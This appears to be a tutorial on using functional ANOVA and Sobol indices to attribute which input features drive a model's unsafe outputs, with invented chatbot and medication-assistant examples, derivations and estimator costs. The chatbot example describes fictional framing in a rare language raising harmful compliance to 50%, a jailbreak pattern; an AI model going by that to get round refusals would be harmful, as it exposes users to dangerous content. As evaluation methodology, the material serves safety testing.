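# Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices for explaining which inputs drive a model's unsafe outputs

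## What is being attributed, and to what?

Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) writes a function of several inputs as the sum of a constant, a term for each input alone, and terms for groups of inputs acting jointly. Each Sobol index is the share of the variation in the function's output that one of these terms accounts for. Engineers and environmental modellers have long used Sobol indices to find out which uncertain inputs matter in a simulation. For an AI system, the method could support statements such as "40% of the variation in this model's harmful-compliance rate comes from feature A, and another 20% from A and B together", where harmful compliance means carrying out a request the model ought to refuse.

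Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, analyze an engineering model with ten inputs that predicts the stress in a material under strain. Input 6 alone accounted for about 70% of the variation in the model's predictions, and inputs 3 and 7 for about 10% and 5%. Inputs 3 and 6 together added 6% beyond their separate contributions. Inputs 4 and 8 accounted for none of the variation. An engineer can use these figures to decide which input to measure more carefully and which to leave alone.

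Percentages like these show how the variation in an output is divided among the inputs, but not how large that variation is. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how much an output varies, from sensitivity analysis, which divides that variation among the inputs. Ideally, uncertainty analysis comes first. If a chatbot's compliance rate moves only between 0.1% and 0.2% whatever anyone types, an input that accounts for 40% of the variation still changes the rate very little.

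### The probability behind a percentage

A black-box model is one that an analyst can query for outputs without using its internals. A customer of a commercial chatbot usually has only this kind of access. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) also applies the term to models that can be inspected but are too complicated for anyone to follow. A feature is any property of the input that the analyst can record or set, such as the language of a request, an applicant's income, or the presence of a particular sentence.

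Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester sends a chatbot one harmful request in four versions. The request is either plain or framed as fiction, and it is either in a common language or in a rare one. The chatbot complies at these rates:

| | Common language | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2% | 4% |
| Fictional framing | 4% | 50% |

If the tester tosses one fair coin to choose the framing and another to choose the language, each feature becomes a random variable, meaning that its value depends on chance. So does the compliance rate, because it depends on the features. The tosses are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the other. All four cells are therefore equally likely, and the average compliance rate is 15%.

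The variance is the average squared distance from that mean. With rates written as fractions of one, it is 0.0409. A conditional expectation is the average over only those cases where a feature has a given value, here 27% with the fictional framing and 3% without it. The variance of these two averages is 0.0144, or 35% of the total, and this share is the main effect of the framing alone. The language has the same share, since the table is symmetrical. The remaining 30% comes from the interaction between the two features. Saltelli and colleagues interpret a single feature's share as the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if that feature could be held constant.

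A feature that never varies has a share of zero. If every query in the analysis has the same system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), the system prompt accounts for none of the variation, even if deleting it would double the number of refusals.

### Changing one thing at a time

A simpler experiment, which changes one feature of an ordinary prompt at a time, would miss interactions between features. With the invented chatbot, the fictional framing alone raises compliance from 2% to 4%, and so does the rare language alone. Adding the two increases to the 2% baseline gives an expected 6% for the combination, but the true figure is 50%. The experiment never tests the combination because it switches each feature back before changing the next.

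*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives an example from chemistry. The amounts of two elements may each matter little to an output while their interaction matters a great deal, which is a sign that compounds containing both elements are important.

Testing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible inputs as the number of features grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, a 2010 paper for mathematical modellers, proves this geometrically, and Saltelli and colleagues repeat the argument. Suppose the possible inputs form a cube with the ordinary case at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middles of the faces but never the corners, so every test point lies within a ball that just touches the faces. That ball fills about half the cube in three dimensions but only a quarter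 of one percent in ten. Similarly, ten on/off features allow 1,024 combinations, and one-at-a-time testing tries 11 of them.

Modellers keep changing one input at a time because the cause of any difference is then plain, and because a simulation is less likely to crash near its usual settings. Saltelli and colleagues accept the practice where the model is known to be linear. For on-off features, it is enough that the effects add up, but nobody knows in advance whether they do in a chatbot, and finding out requires testing combinations of features.

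### Three choices before any index

No index exists until the analyst has chosen a safety score, a set of features and an input distribution.

The analysis explains a safety score, which is a single number computed from the model's output. The score might be a classifier's estimate of how harmful a response is, a refusal indicator (1 for a refusal, 0 for anything else), or the log-probability the model assigns to a given answer, if the interface reveals it. Since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, the analyst must also decide whether to average over repeated answers or treat the randomness as another source of variation.

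The share of variation attributed to an input can depend greatly on which score is analysed. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 language models safe and unsafe requests under many system prompts and computed two scores from the refusals. Discriminability is high when a model refuses unsafe requests much more often than safe ones, and the response criterion measures how readily a model refuses requests of any kind. The type of system prompt explained 0.286 of the variation in the criterion and 0.080 of the variation in discriminability, after setting aside what the other factors explained. These are partial shares, so they differ from Sobol indices, which divide by the whole variance. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, against 850 for the ten open-weight models, so their scores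 are much noisier.

A refusal indicator also discards information. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six kinds, including asking for clarification and offering safe help, and note that standard evaluations often count a clarifying question as a refusal. Even a change of scale, such as taking the logarithm of a probability, can alter the shares of variance.

The choice of features can also make the attribution misleading. For example, an analyst can keep "language", with five possible values, as one feature or recode it as five yes-or-no features, a common step in preparing data. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, warn that this recoding produces fictitious interactions among the new columns, caused by the encoding rather than the model. Treating a group of features as one, however, is legitimate and often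 makes the result easier to read.

The input distribution is how often each combination of feature values occurs in the analysis. Suppose that only one request in ten to the invented chatbot is in the rare language, while a fair coin still decides the framing. The four compliance rates stay the same, but the framing's share falls from 35% to about 10%, the language's rises to 49%, and the interaction's rises to 41%. A Sobol index depends on both the model and the input distribution, so a report that gives the index without the distribution is incomplete.

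The right distribution depends on the purpose. Real traffic suits an inquiry into what goes wrong in use, while equal weights suit a stress test in which rare combinations deserve as much attention as common ones. A developer could play down a feature by varying it less. Saltelli and colleagues describe the temptation to "massage" the assumed ranges of the inputs until the output looks acceptable, and they want auditors to check for it.

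Francom and Nachtsheim advise analysts to establish early on whether the inputs can vary independently. If they cannot, the attributions depend on how the analyst fills in the features that are not under study. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods: holding these features at a fixed baseline, drawing them from their overall distribution, and drawing them from their distribution given the features under study. The last two give the same result when features are independent but differ when features are correlated, even if the model is a plain weighted sum. In such a model, the last method gives a main effect to a feature with a weight of zero if it is correlated with a feature that has a nonzero weight.

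### Tables, designed prompts and masks

Work on AI systems applies the method in three settings, which answer different questions.

In one setting, the features are the columns of a table, such as the income, age and employment that a bank's algorithm uses to decide on loans. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats decision algorithms this way and shows that several common measures of fairness are also sensitivity indices. The analyst wants to know which recorded attributes account for the differences in decisions between people. The input distribution comes from the population, in which income and age are correlated and some combinations of attributes never occur.

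In another, the analyst designs the prompts, and the features are the factors of the design, such as topic, system prompt or language. Gupta and Tanwisuth crossed eight types of system prompt with three levels of clarity, wrote three wordings for each combination, and kept the users' requests fixed. Because every type appears with every level of clarity, those two factors are independent by construction. Such a design can show which factor affects refusals across the prompts the researchers wrote. However, the researchers chose to weight the eight types equally, and no deployed chatbot receives them in equal numbers.

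Masking tests which parts of a single input the output depended on. The analyst divides the input into parts, such as the sentences of a prompt or the patches of an image, and randomly removes or replaces some of them to see how the output changes. Each part is then an on-off feature. If each part is kept independently with probability one half, functional ANOVA coincides with the well-developed Fourier analysis of on-off functions. Ferrere and colleagues remark that data rarely meet this condition. Masking can meet it by design because the analyst sets the probabilities, though many of the resulting prompts are unlike any a user would send.

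Findings from one setting do not carry over to another. For example, if masking shows that a single word triggered a refusal in one prompt, that is poor evidence that the word's topic drives refusals in general.

### One output or many

Sobol′ calls an analysis local if it examines how the output responds near one particular input, and global if it considers the model over the whole range of inputs. He describes a global index as a tool for studying the model rather than any one of its solutions. It therefore suits a regulator worried about a pattern of harmful responses better than someone investigating a single response, who wants a local explanation.

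Functional ANOVA can explain both a single output and the variation across outputs, as Fumagalli and colleagues set out. Evaluating the parts at one input explains that output, and taking their variances over many inputs explains the variation. If fair coins again decide the invented chatbot's inputs, the 50% compliance rate for a fictional request in a rare language is the average of 15%, plus 12 points for the framing, 12 for the language and 11 for the interaction. For a plain request in a common language, each main effect is minus 12 points. Variance shares have no such signs, so a share of 35% doesn't show whether the framing makes compliance more or less likely.

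In a local example, Ferrere and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, showed it an 8 and decomposed the probability it gave to "3". The pixels on the right, where the two shapes overlap, raised that probability, and the pixels on the left that close the loops of the 8 lowered it. Masking falls between local and global analysis, because it explains one input using the variation in the model's output over many masked copies of that input.

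A large index for an input shows that the output depends on that input, whether or not the dependence is a fault. A model that refuses questions about building weapons and answers questions about cooking will have a large index for topic, even though it is behaving as it should. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore separate the influence of features on a model's predictions from their influence on its performance. Measuring influence on performance requires knowing the right answers.

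### From U-statistics to machine learning

Many later works, including *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018), trace the functional ANOVA decomposition to Hoeffding, who studied U-statistics in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). U-statistics are averages of a fixed function over all the ways of picking a few observations from a sample. Hoeffding wanted to show that their distribution approaches the normal curve as the sample grows.

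Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved that a function can be split into parts of different dimensions, and proposed a way to estimate by random sampling how sensitive the function is to any group of variables. An English version followed in 1993, so the work is cited under both dates. In 2001, he called the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm the breakthrough because it needs only the function's values. The method therefore also suits a chatbot that can be reached only through an interface. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, built on his work and introduced the total index, which combines a variable's main effect with every interaction that includes it.

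Machine learning adopted these ideas late and partly reinvented them. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that the field often failed to credit the older work. By their account, Jerome Friedman redeveloped part of the decomposition in 2001 as partial dependence, and Giles Hooker's papers of 2004 and 2007 introduced functional ANOVA to the field. In 2014 Frank Hutter and co-authors used it to find out which training settings affect a model's performance, and in 2021 Thomas Fel and co-authors applied Sobol indices to the regions of an image. Ferrere and colleagues have since derived an explicit formula for features with finitely many values, whether or not the features are correlated. With up to roughly 10,000 combinations of values, an ordinary computer can recover every interaction exactly, but the answer is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination can occur.

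## How are main effects and interactions separated?

Functional ANOVA separates the effects of different inputs by averaging. An invented medication assistant can illustrate each step. A nurse types in a request and the assistant recommends a dose. Let A be 1 if the patient is a child and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if the request uses units that the assistant rarely met in training and 0 if not. The safety score f is the probability that the recommended dose is unsafe:

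f = 0.02 + 0.08A + 0.10B + 0.60AB

| | Familiar units | Unfamiliar units |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2% | 12% |
| Child | 10% | 80% |

A tester who can only query the assistant would not see the formula but could estimate the four rates. Suppose first that A and B are independent and each equals 1 in half of all requests.

### From the mean to the pairs

The constant in the decomposition is the mean of f over all requests. The four cells are equally likely, so it is 0.26.

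Holding A fixed and averaging over B gives the conditional expectation E(f | A), which is 0.45 for children and 0.07 for adults. Subtracting the mean gives the main effect f_A, which is +0.19 for a child and −0.19 for an adult. Likewise, E(f | B) is 0.46 for unfamiliar units and 0.06 for familiar ones, so f_B is +0.20 and −0.20 respectively.

When both features are fixed, nothing is left to average over, so E(f | A, B) equals f. The interaction, f_AB, is f minus the mean and both main effects. For a child and unfamiliar units, it is 0.80 − 0.26 − 0.19 − 0.20 = 0.15.

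| Request | Mean | f_A | f_B | f_AB | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, familiar units | 0.26 | −0.19 | −0.20 | +0.15 | 0.02 |
| Child, familiar units | 0.26 | +0.19 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adult, unfamiliar units | 0.26 | −0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Child, unfamiliar units | 0.26 | +0.19 | +0.20 | +0.15 | 0.80 |

The interaction in the top row is +0.15, even though neither risk factor is present, because it corrects the sum of the mean and the main effects, which would give that request a probability of −0.13. The components are adjustments to an average, so they need not make sense as probabilities individually.

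*Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) traces this way of splitting tables to a 1923 study of potato varieties and manures by Fisher and Mackenzie, and illustrates it with made-up yields for three fertilizers and four varieties. The mean yield is 123.0 kg. One fertilizer adds 19.4 kg on average and one variety subtracts 17.6 kg. The two together yield 12.9 kg less than the mean plus these two effects, and this difference is their interaction.

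The same recipe works for any number of independent inputs. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, states it recursively: to get the component for a group of inputs, average f over every input outside the group, then subtract the components of all smaller groups inside it, including the constant. Working through the subtractions gives a formula that Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, present as the standard result for independent inputs:

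f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) E(f | X_T), summed over all groups T contained in S

Here S is the group whose component we want, X_T stands for the inputs in group T, and |S| and |T| count the inputs in each group. The sum includes S itself and the empty group, for which the conditional expectation is just the mean. For two inputs the formula becomes

f_AB = E(f | A, B) − E(f | A) − E(f | B) + E(f)

The formula adds the mean back because each of the two subtracted averages contains it, so subtracting both removes it twice. For three inputs, the formula takes the average given all three, subtracts the averages given each pair, adds back the averages given each single input, and subtracts the mean. Mathematicians call this pattern inclusion-exclusion, or Möbius inversion. With d inputs there are 2^d components, including the constant, so three inputs give 8 and ten give 1,024.

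Owen notes in the 2012 paper that Hoeffding and Sobol′ reached this decomposition from opposite directions. Hoeffding started with the whole function and split it into pieces, while Sobol′, in a 1969 book, wrote the function as a sum of simple terms and then grouped the terms that involved the same variables.

### Why the variances add

All the components are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different components averages to zero under the input distribution. The proof takes two steps.

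Each component f_S averages to zero over any input X_i in the group S when the other inputs are held fixed. This is because the inclusion-exclusion formula pairs each group T that lacks i with the same group plus i, and gives their terms opposite signs. Averaging E(f | X_T, X_i) over X_i gives E(f | X_T), since X_i is independent of the other inputs, so the two terms in each pair cancel. In the table above, f_AB averages to zero along each row and down each column of the original two-by-two grid.

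For any two different components f_S and f_T, at least one input i belongs to one group but not the other. We can assume it belongs to S. If we average the product f_S f_T over X_i first, f_T acts as a constant because it does not involve X_i, and f_S averages to zero. The product therefore averages to zero overall.

The argument assumes only that the inputs are independent and the averages exist, so it holds however the assistant computes its answer. But independence is essential. If requests about children tended to come with unfamiliar units, averaging over B would mean something different for children than for adults, and only the weaker condition of hierarchical orthogonality would be available.

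Francom and Nachtsheim set out the route from here to variances in four steps. Square both sides of the decomposition, subtract the squared mean, and take expectations, at which point orthogonality removes every product of two different components. Then, since each component apart from the constant has mean zero, the expectation of its square is its variance. The outcome is

Var(f) = sum of Var(f_S) over all non-empty groups S

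For the assistant, the variance of f_A is 0.19² = 0.0361, that of f_B is 0.20² = 0.0400, and that of f_AB is 0.15² = 0.0225. They add up to 0.0986, the same as the variance computed directly from the four rates.

Most ways of splitting f lack this property. The original formula is a sum of a constant, a term in A, a term in B and a joint term. If the baseline is an adult with familiar units, it is also the baseline version of functional ANOVA described by Fumagalli and colleagues. But its terms are correlated, because A equals 1 whenever AB does. The variances of 0.08A, 0.10B and 0.60AB are 0.0016, 0.0025 and 0.0675. Their sum is 0.0716, which is 0.0270 less than the variance of f. The difference comes from the correlations between the terms, and there is no obvious way to assign it to one feature or another.

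### Where the 0.60 goes

In the formula, the joint term has by far the largest coefficient, yet the interaction has the smallest of the three variances. According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. A and B have means of one half, so part of their product behaves like a main effect. If a is the frequency of child patients and b the frequency of unfamiliar units, the components are

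f_A = (0.08 + 0.60b)(A − a)

f_B = (0.10 + 0.60a)(B − b)

f_AB = 0.60(A − a)(B − b)

The 0.60 appears in all three. A child patient raises the risk by 8 percentage points if the units are familiar and by 68 points if they are not. Half the requests use unfamiliar units, so the main effect uses the average of the two, 38 points. The interaction accounts only for departures from that average.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, studied additive models with interactions, which predict an outcome by adding up separate terms for single features and for pairs. Without a rule for separating main effects from interactions, an analyst can move an effect between the pair term and the single terms without changing any prediction, so the same function can appear to have strong main effects or none. Lengerich and colleagues fixed this by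 subtracting the average of each row and column from the interaction table, adding those averages to the main effects, and repeating until every row and column averaged to zero. The result is the functional ANOVA. On several real datasets, the effects before and after this procedure differed greatly and sometimes contradicted each other.

The simplest example compares the logical operations AND and OR. When each input is on half the time, the two operations have the same main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign. A medication assistant that fails only when two features are both present therefore has the same variance shares as one that fails when either is present, with a third for each feature and a third for the interaction. The first assistant fails on a quarter of requests and the second on three quarters. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, an analyst needs the failure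 rates or the signed components as well as the indices.

Correlation between two features is also different from interaction between them, as *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* stresses. Correlation is about how often the features occur together, while an interaction means that the score responds to their combination in a way their separate effects do not predict. Two features can be correlated without interacting, or interact without being correlated.

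### First-order, higher-order and total indices

The Sobol index of a component is its variance divided by the variance of f. A main effect has a first-order index, an interaction between two inputs has a second-order index, and so on. The indices of all the components add up to 1. For the assistant, they are about 37% for the child patient, 41% for the units and 23% for the interaction, which total 101% because of rounding.

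In *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008) advise analysts to choose which question they want Sobol indices to answer before they start. One such question is which input to fix to reduce the variance most. The first-order index identifies that input, since it measures the average fall in variance from knowing an input.

Learning the units reduces the variance only on average. If a nurse tells the tester that the units are familiar, the risk is either 2% or 10%, and the remaining variance drops from 0.0986 to 0.0016. If the units are unfamiliar, the risk is either 12% or 80%, and the variance rises to 0.1156, so in half of all cases the tester is less certain than before. The average over the two cases is 0.0586, which is 0.0400 less than the original variance. This reduction equals the variance of f_B.

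An analyst can safely ignore an input if its total index is small, because this index counts both the input's own effect and every interaction that includes it. A small first-order index is not enough, since it leaves out the interactions. In the example, the total indices are 59% for the child patient and 63% for the units. An equivalent definition, which Francom and Nachtsheim find relatively intuitive, is the average variance that remains once every other input is known, as a fraction of the total variance. For the child patient, an average variance of 0.0586 remains once the units are known, which is 59% of the total variance of 0.0986.

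The gap between an input's total and first-order indices is the share of variance due to interactions involving that input. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), close values mean that the input has no interactions, while a large gap points to strong ones. For both features of the assistant, the gap is 23 percentage points, all of it from f_AB. With more features, the gap can combine interactions with many partners, and the analyst needs the indices of specific pairs to identify them. To get a pair's index, the analyst can compute the variance share of E(f | X_i, X_j), which contains both main effects and the interaction, and subtract the two first-order indices.

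Total indices usually add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every input in it. Here the sum is 1.23. Owen shows that this sum is the function's mean dimension, which is the average number of inputs per component, weighted by variance. A function with no interactions has a mean dimension of 1. An analyst who wants one figure per input, with the figures summing to 1, can split each interaction equally among its inputs, which gives a version of the Shapley value.

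A feature can have a first-order index of zero and still strongly affect the output. In an example from the *Primer*, the output is a sum of four products, each a weight multiplied by a quantity that is negative as often as positive. All four weights have first-order indices of zero, because increasing a weight raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. But the largest index in the analysis, 0.578, is for the interaction between the fourth weight and the quantity it multiplies. A plot of the output against that weight is cone-shaped, because the average output stays level while the spread grows.

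Something similar could easily happen in a safety test. Suppose another assistant gives an unsafe dose exactly when the nurse enters a weight in pounds while the hospital's system is set to kilograms, or the reverse. If the nurse and the system are each equally likely to use either unit, independently of each other, neither choice has a main effect. Both first-order indices are then zero, while both total indices are 100%. Testers who screened features by their first-order indices would drop the only two that matter.

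The *Primer* by Saltelli and colleagues, by contrast, describes a total index of zero as a necessary and sufficient condition for an input to have no influence. For total indices that are small but not zero, Sobol′ proved bounds on the error caused by fixing the input at a single value. The mean squared error in the output, as a fraction of the output's variance, is never less than the input's total index. If the value is picked at random, there is at least a 50% chance that the error is less than three times the index.

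Sobol′ also proved that the error from dropping a set of components equals the sum of their indices. Describing the medication assistant with only a constant and two main effects would therefore miss 23% of the variance and put the risk for a child with unfamiliar units at 65% instead of 80%. In one of Sobol′'s test cases, a product of eight functions, the two important variables had first-order indices of 0.329 each and the other six had 0.021 each, which together make up 78% of the variance. The interaction of the two important variables added another 11%, and no third-order index exceeded 0.002. In their experiments with *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues also found that components of one or two inputs were often enough to capture most of the variance. Where this holds, an analyst does not need all 1,023 indices of a ten-feature problem. The analyst has to check this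 by adding up the indices computed so far, since the shortfall from 1 is the share of variance still missing.

### The same assistant with different patients

Now suppose that only 10% of requests concern children and only 10% use unfamiliar units, still independently. Each kind of request carries the same risk as before, but the main effects average over a different mix. A child patient now raises the risk by 14 percentage points on average instead of 38, because unfamiliar units are rarer. Putting a = b = 0.1 into the component formulas gives the middle column below. The last column shows a hospital where few requests concern children but half use unfamiliar units.

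| | Each present 50% of the time | Each present 10% of the time | Children 10%, unfamiliar units 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 26% | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| Variance | 0.0986 | 0.0070 | 0.0275 |
| Child patient alone | 37% | 25% | 47% |
| Units alone | 41% | 33% | 23% |
| Interaction | 23% | 42% | 29% |

When both features become less common, going from 50% of requests to 10%, the interaction's share of the variance rises from the smallest to the largest. This is because the interaction's variance falls by a factor of roughly 8, from 0.0225 to 0.0029, while the variances of the main effects fall by factors of about 20 and 17. If each feature is present in only 1% of requests, the interaction's share drops back to 16%, because the two features then almost never occur together.

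In the last column, the two features have changed places, and the share for the child-patient feature is twice that for the units feature. Such reversals also occur in practice. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the distributions of individual inputs altered the order of the indices. A ranking of risk factors from one hospital may therefore be wrong for another, even if both use the same assistant.

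Whether an interaction exists can depend on the input distribution. In a children's hospital A is always 1, so the risk is 0.10 + 0.70B. The units account for all of the variance, and there is no interaction. More generally, Saltelli and colleagues note in the *Primer* that a model can gain or lose interactions without any change to its equation if an analyst lets a constant vary or holds a variable fixed.

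The components, like the indices, describe a model together with an input distribution. Lengerich and colleagues write that effects "can only be understood in conjunction with a data distribution". They recommend using the true distribution of the data, but add that estimating it from limited data is a fundamental difficulty. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) explains that even two yes-or-no features require three numbers to specify their joint distribution: the frequency of each feature and the probability that both occur. Assuming independence makes the third number the product of the other two, but the frequencies still have to be specified.

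Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, note that analysts usually have to choose input distributions from little evidence. They propose a check for independent inputs that vary over a continuous range. It computes how fast an index changes as each input's distribution changes, finds the direction in which the index is most sensitive, and shifts the distribution that way. It then recalculates the indices by reweighting the existing model runs, without further runs. Reweighting makes the estimates noisier, so Hart and Gremaud suggest limiting the shift so that the estimates' standard deviation grows by no more than half.

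The check is much simpler when there are only a few on-off features. A tester who has measured the assistant's four failure rates can use the formulas above to recalculate every index for any pair of frequencies. It would make sense to publish the rates along with the indices, so that each hospital could recalculate the indices for its own mix of patients.

### Shares of variance and shares of harm

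It is tempting to read an interaction index of 42% as meaning that the combination of child patients and unfamiliar units causes 42% of the unsafe doses. Counting the doses shows otherwise. Out of 10,000 requests, the assistant would produce the following numbers of unsafe doses:

| Request | Each feature present 50% of the time | Each feature present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, familiar units | 50 | 162 |
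| Child, familiar units | 250 | 90 |
| Adult, unfamiliar units | 300 | 108 |
| Child, unfamiliar units | 2,000 | 80 |
| All requests | 2,600 | 440 |

When both features go from common to rare, the interaction's share of the variance rises from 23% to 42%, while the share of unsafe doses received by children with unfamiliar units falls from 77% to 18%.

The largest source of harm in the second column is a background risk of 2% that applies to every request, whatever the patient or units. Over 10,000 requests, it produces 200 of the 440 unsafe doses. Because it is constant, it adds nothing to the variance and is not reflected in any Sobol index. Removing the 0.60AB term from the formula would prevent only 60 unsafe doses, but a developer who worked down the list of indices would start with that interaction and might never get to the background risk.

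The score is also the same for every unsafe dose, though one may be a slight excess and another fatal. An input's importance can change when an analyst measures consequences instead of events. Owen's slides report that, in a simplified model of a river that may overflow a dyke, the yearly maximum flow has a total index of 0.72 for the height of the river but 0.48 for the resulting cost in euros. The height of the dyke does not affect the river's height but has an index of 0.17 for the cost.

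An index of 25% for child patients does not mean that children, or the nurses who treat them, are to blame for a quarter of the unsafe doses. The cause might be a lack of paediatric examples in the training data, and responsibility might lie with whoever approved the assistant for use on children's wards. The calculation also treats features that people can change the same way as features they cannot. Nobody can change a patient's age, but a hospital could convert all quantities to familiar units before they reach the assistant. With both features at 10%, this would cut the unsafe doses from 440 to 280, and many of the prevented doses would have gone to children.

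Deliberate misuse further weakens the link between variance and harm. Owen describes the total index as a limit on the damage an adversary could do by controlling an input, but damage here means variance under the chosen input distribution, and real adversaries do not draw their inputs from it. Someone who wanted an unsafe dose from the assistant would enter a child's details in unfamiliar units every time and would succeed in 80% of attempts, however rare such requests are among ordinary users.

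## How are the indices estimated from queries, and what do they cost?

The medication assistant received only four kinds of request, so a tester could measure all four failure rates and calculate every index from them. A chatbot test with ten prompt factors and four possible values for each has about a million combinations, which is too many to query, so the tester has to estimate the indices from a sample. The usual method, pick-freeze, compares the scores of two inputs that share some features ("frozen") and have the others redrawn at random ("picked").

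### Two samples and their hybrids

The tester draws two independent lists of N inputs from the input distribution and writes them as matrices A and B, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. (The letters no longer stand for the assistant's two features.) For each feature i, the tester builds a hybrid matrix C(i), which copies A except that column i comes from B. For the medication assistant, one row of each matrix might be:

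| Matrix | Patient | Units | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Child | Familiar | 10% |
| B | Adult | Unfamiliar | 12% |
| C(units) | Child | Unfamiliar | 80% |
| C(patient) | Adult | Familiar | 2% |

After querying the model on every row, the tester applies two formulas due to Jansen:

total index of i ≈ average of (f(A_j) − f(C(i)_j))² ÷ 2V

first-order index of i ≈ 1 − average of (f(B_j) − f(C(i)_j))² ÷ 2V

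Here f(A_j) is the score for row j of A, V is the variance of the scores on A, and each average is over all N rows.

The formulas work because the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution averages twice the variance. Rows A_j and C(i)_j differ only in feature i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs is the variance that remains once every other feature is known, which the total index measures. Rows B_j and C(i)_j share only feature i, so the same calculation gives the variance that remains once only feature i is known. Subtracting that from the total variance leaves the variance of the main effect.

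Papers differ on which matrix supplies the swapped column. For example, *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens*, a 2026 paper on infection risk, compares C(i) with B to estimate the total index. An analyst who mixed the two conventions would report 1 minus the first-order index as the total index.

Several other formulas use the same queries. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight of them on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and budgets of 10 to 1,000 runs. Jansen's was among the most accurate for both ranking the inputs and estimating the indices. As *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) notes, Jansen's estimate is also never negative, and it is zero for an input with no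 influence. The second property holds only if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

Small first-order indices are harder to estimate. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) explains that the classical pick-freeze formula, which multiplies scores instead of subtracting them, performs poorly for them because it takes the difference of two nearly equal numbers. Jansen's first-order formula also subtracts a number close to 1 from 1 when the index is small. For indices below about 0.1, Zhang and Chen point to a formula by Owen that uses four related sets of inputs instead of two.

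### A budget for ten prompt factors

With d features, the tester needs scores for A, B and d hybrid matrices, which takes N(d + 2) queries. Ten prompt features and N = 1,000 require 12,000 queries. If responses average 500 tokens, the chatbot must generate 6 million tokens, and an automatic judge must grade 12,000 responses.

Ten factors form 45 pairs. Estimating their interactions by building another hybrid matrix for each pair, with both columns swapped, raises the total to 57,000 queries. Adding the reverse hybrids instead, which copy B except for one column from A, brings the total to N(2d + 2) queries, or 22,000 here. Puy and colleagues define both sets of hybrids. If one hybrid copies A with column i from B, and another copies B with column j from A, the two agree on exactly columns i and j. Comparing their outputs gives the variance that the pair explains, and subtracting the two main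 effects leaves the interaction. Each interaction is calculated from three estimates, so it is affected by the errors in all three.

| Design for ten factors, N = 1,000 | Queries |
|---|---|
| First-order and total indices | 12,000 |
| The same, plus all pairs | 22,000 |
| Every combination, two values per factor | 1,024 |
| Every combination, four values per factor | 1,048,576 |

If all ten factors are on-off, pick-freeze is a poor choice because it would send the same 1,024 prompts repeatedly. Sending each prompt once takes fewer queries and gives all 1,023 indices, with no error except the randomness of the answers. For factors with more values, the tester can save queries by grouping related factors. Sorting the ten factors into four groups would halve the number of queries to 6,000, but the tester wouldn't learn which factor in a group matters.

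The result's accuracy depends on N. If the tester can see the assistant's exact risk for each request and knows the total variance, the estimated total index for the units has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 100 rows and 3 points with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many rows.

The ranking of inputs stabilizes after fewer queries than the index values do. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used only 32 rows to rank 121 regions of an image, which took 3,936 queries. In a separate test on 500 images with 49 regions each, they compared rankings from fewer queries with the ranking after 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 queries and 0.97 after 7,000. Because the reference ranking came from the same method, the test measures whether the rankings are stable,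 not whether they are right.

### Sampling more evenly and measuring the error

Random points leave gaps and clusters. Quasi-random sequences, including one that Sobol′ devised, spread the points more evenly, so the same number of queries usually gives a more accurate estimate. The tester generates one sequence with 2d columns and splits the columns in half to get A and B. The tester then has to translate the sequence's numbers, which lie between 0 and 1, into prompts. For a factor with four equally likely values, each quarter of the range can stand for one value.

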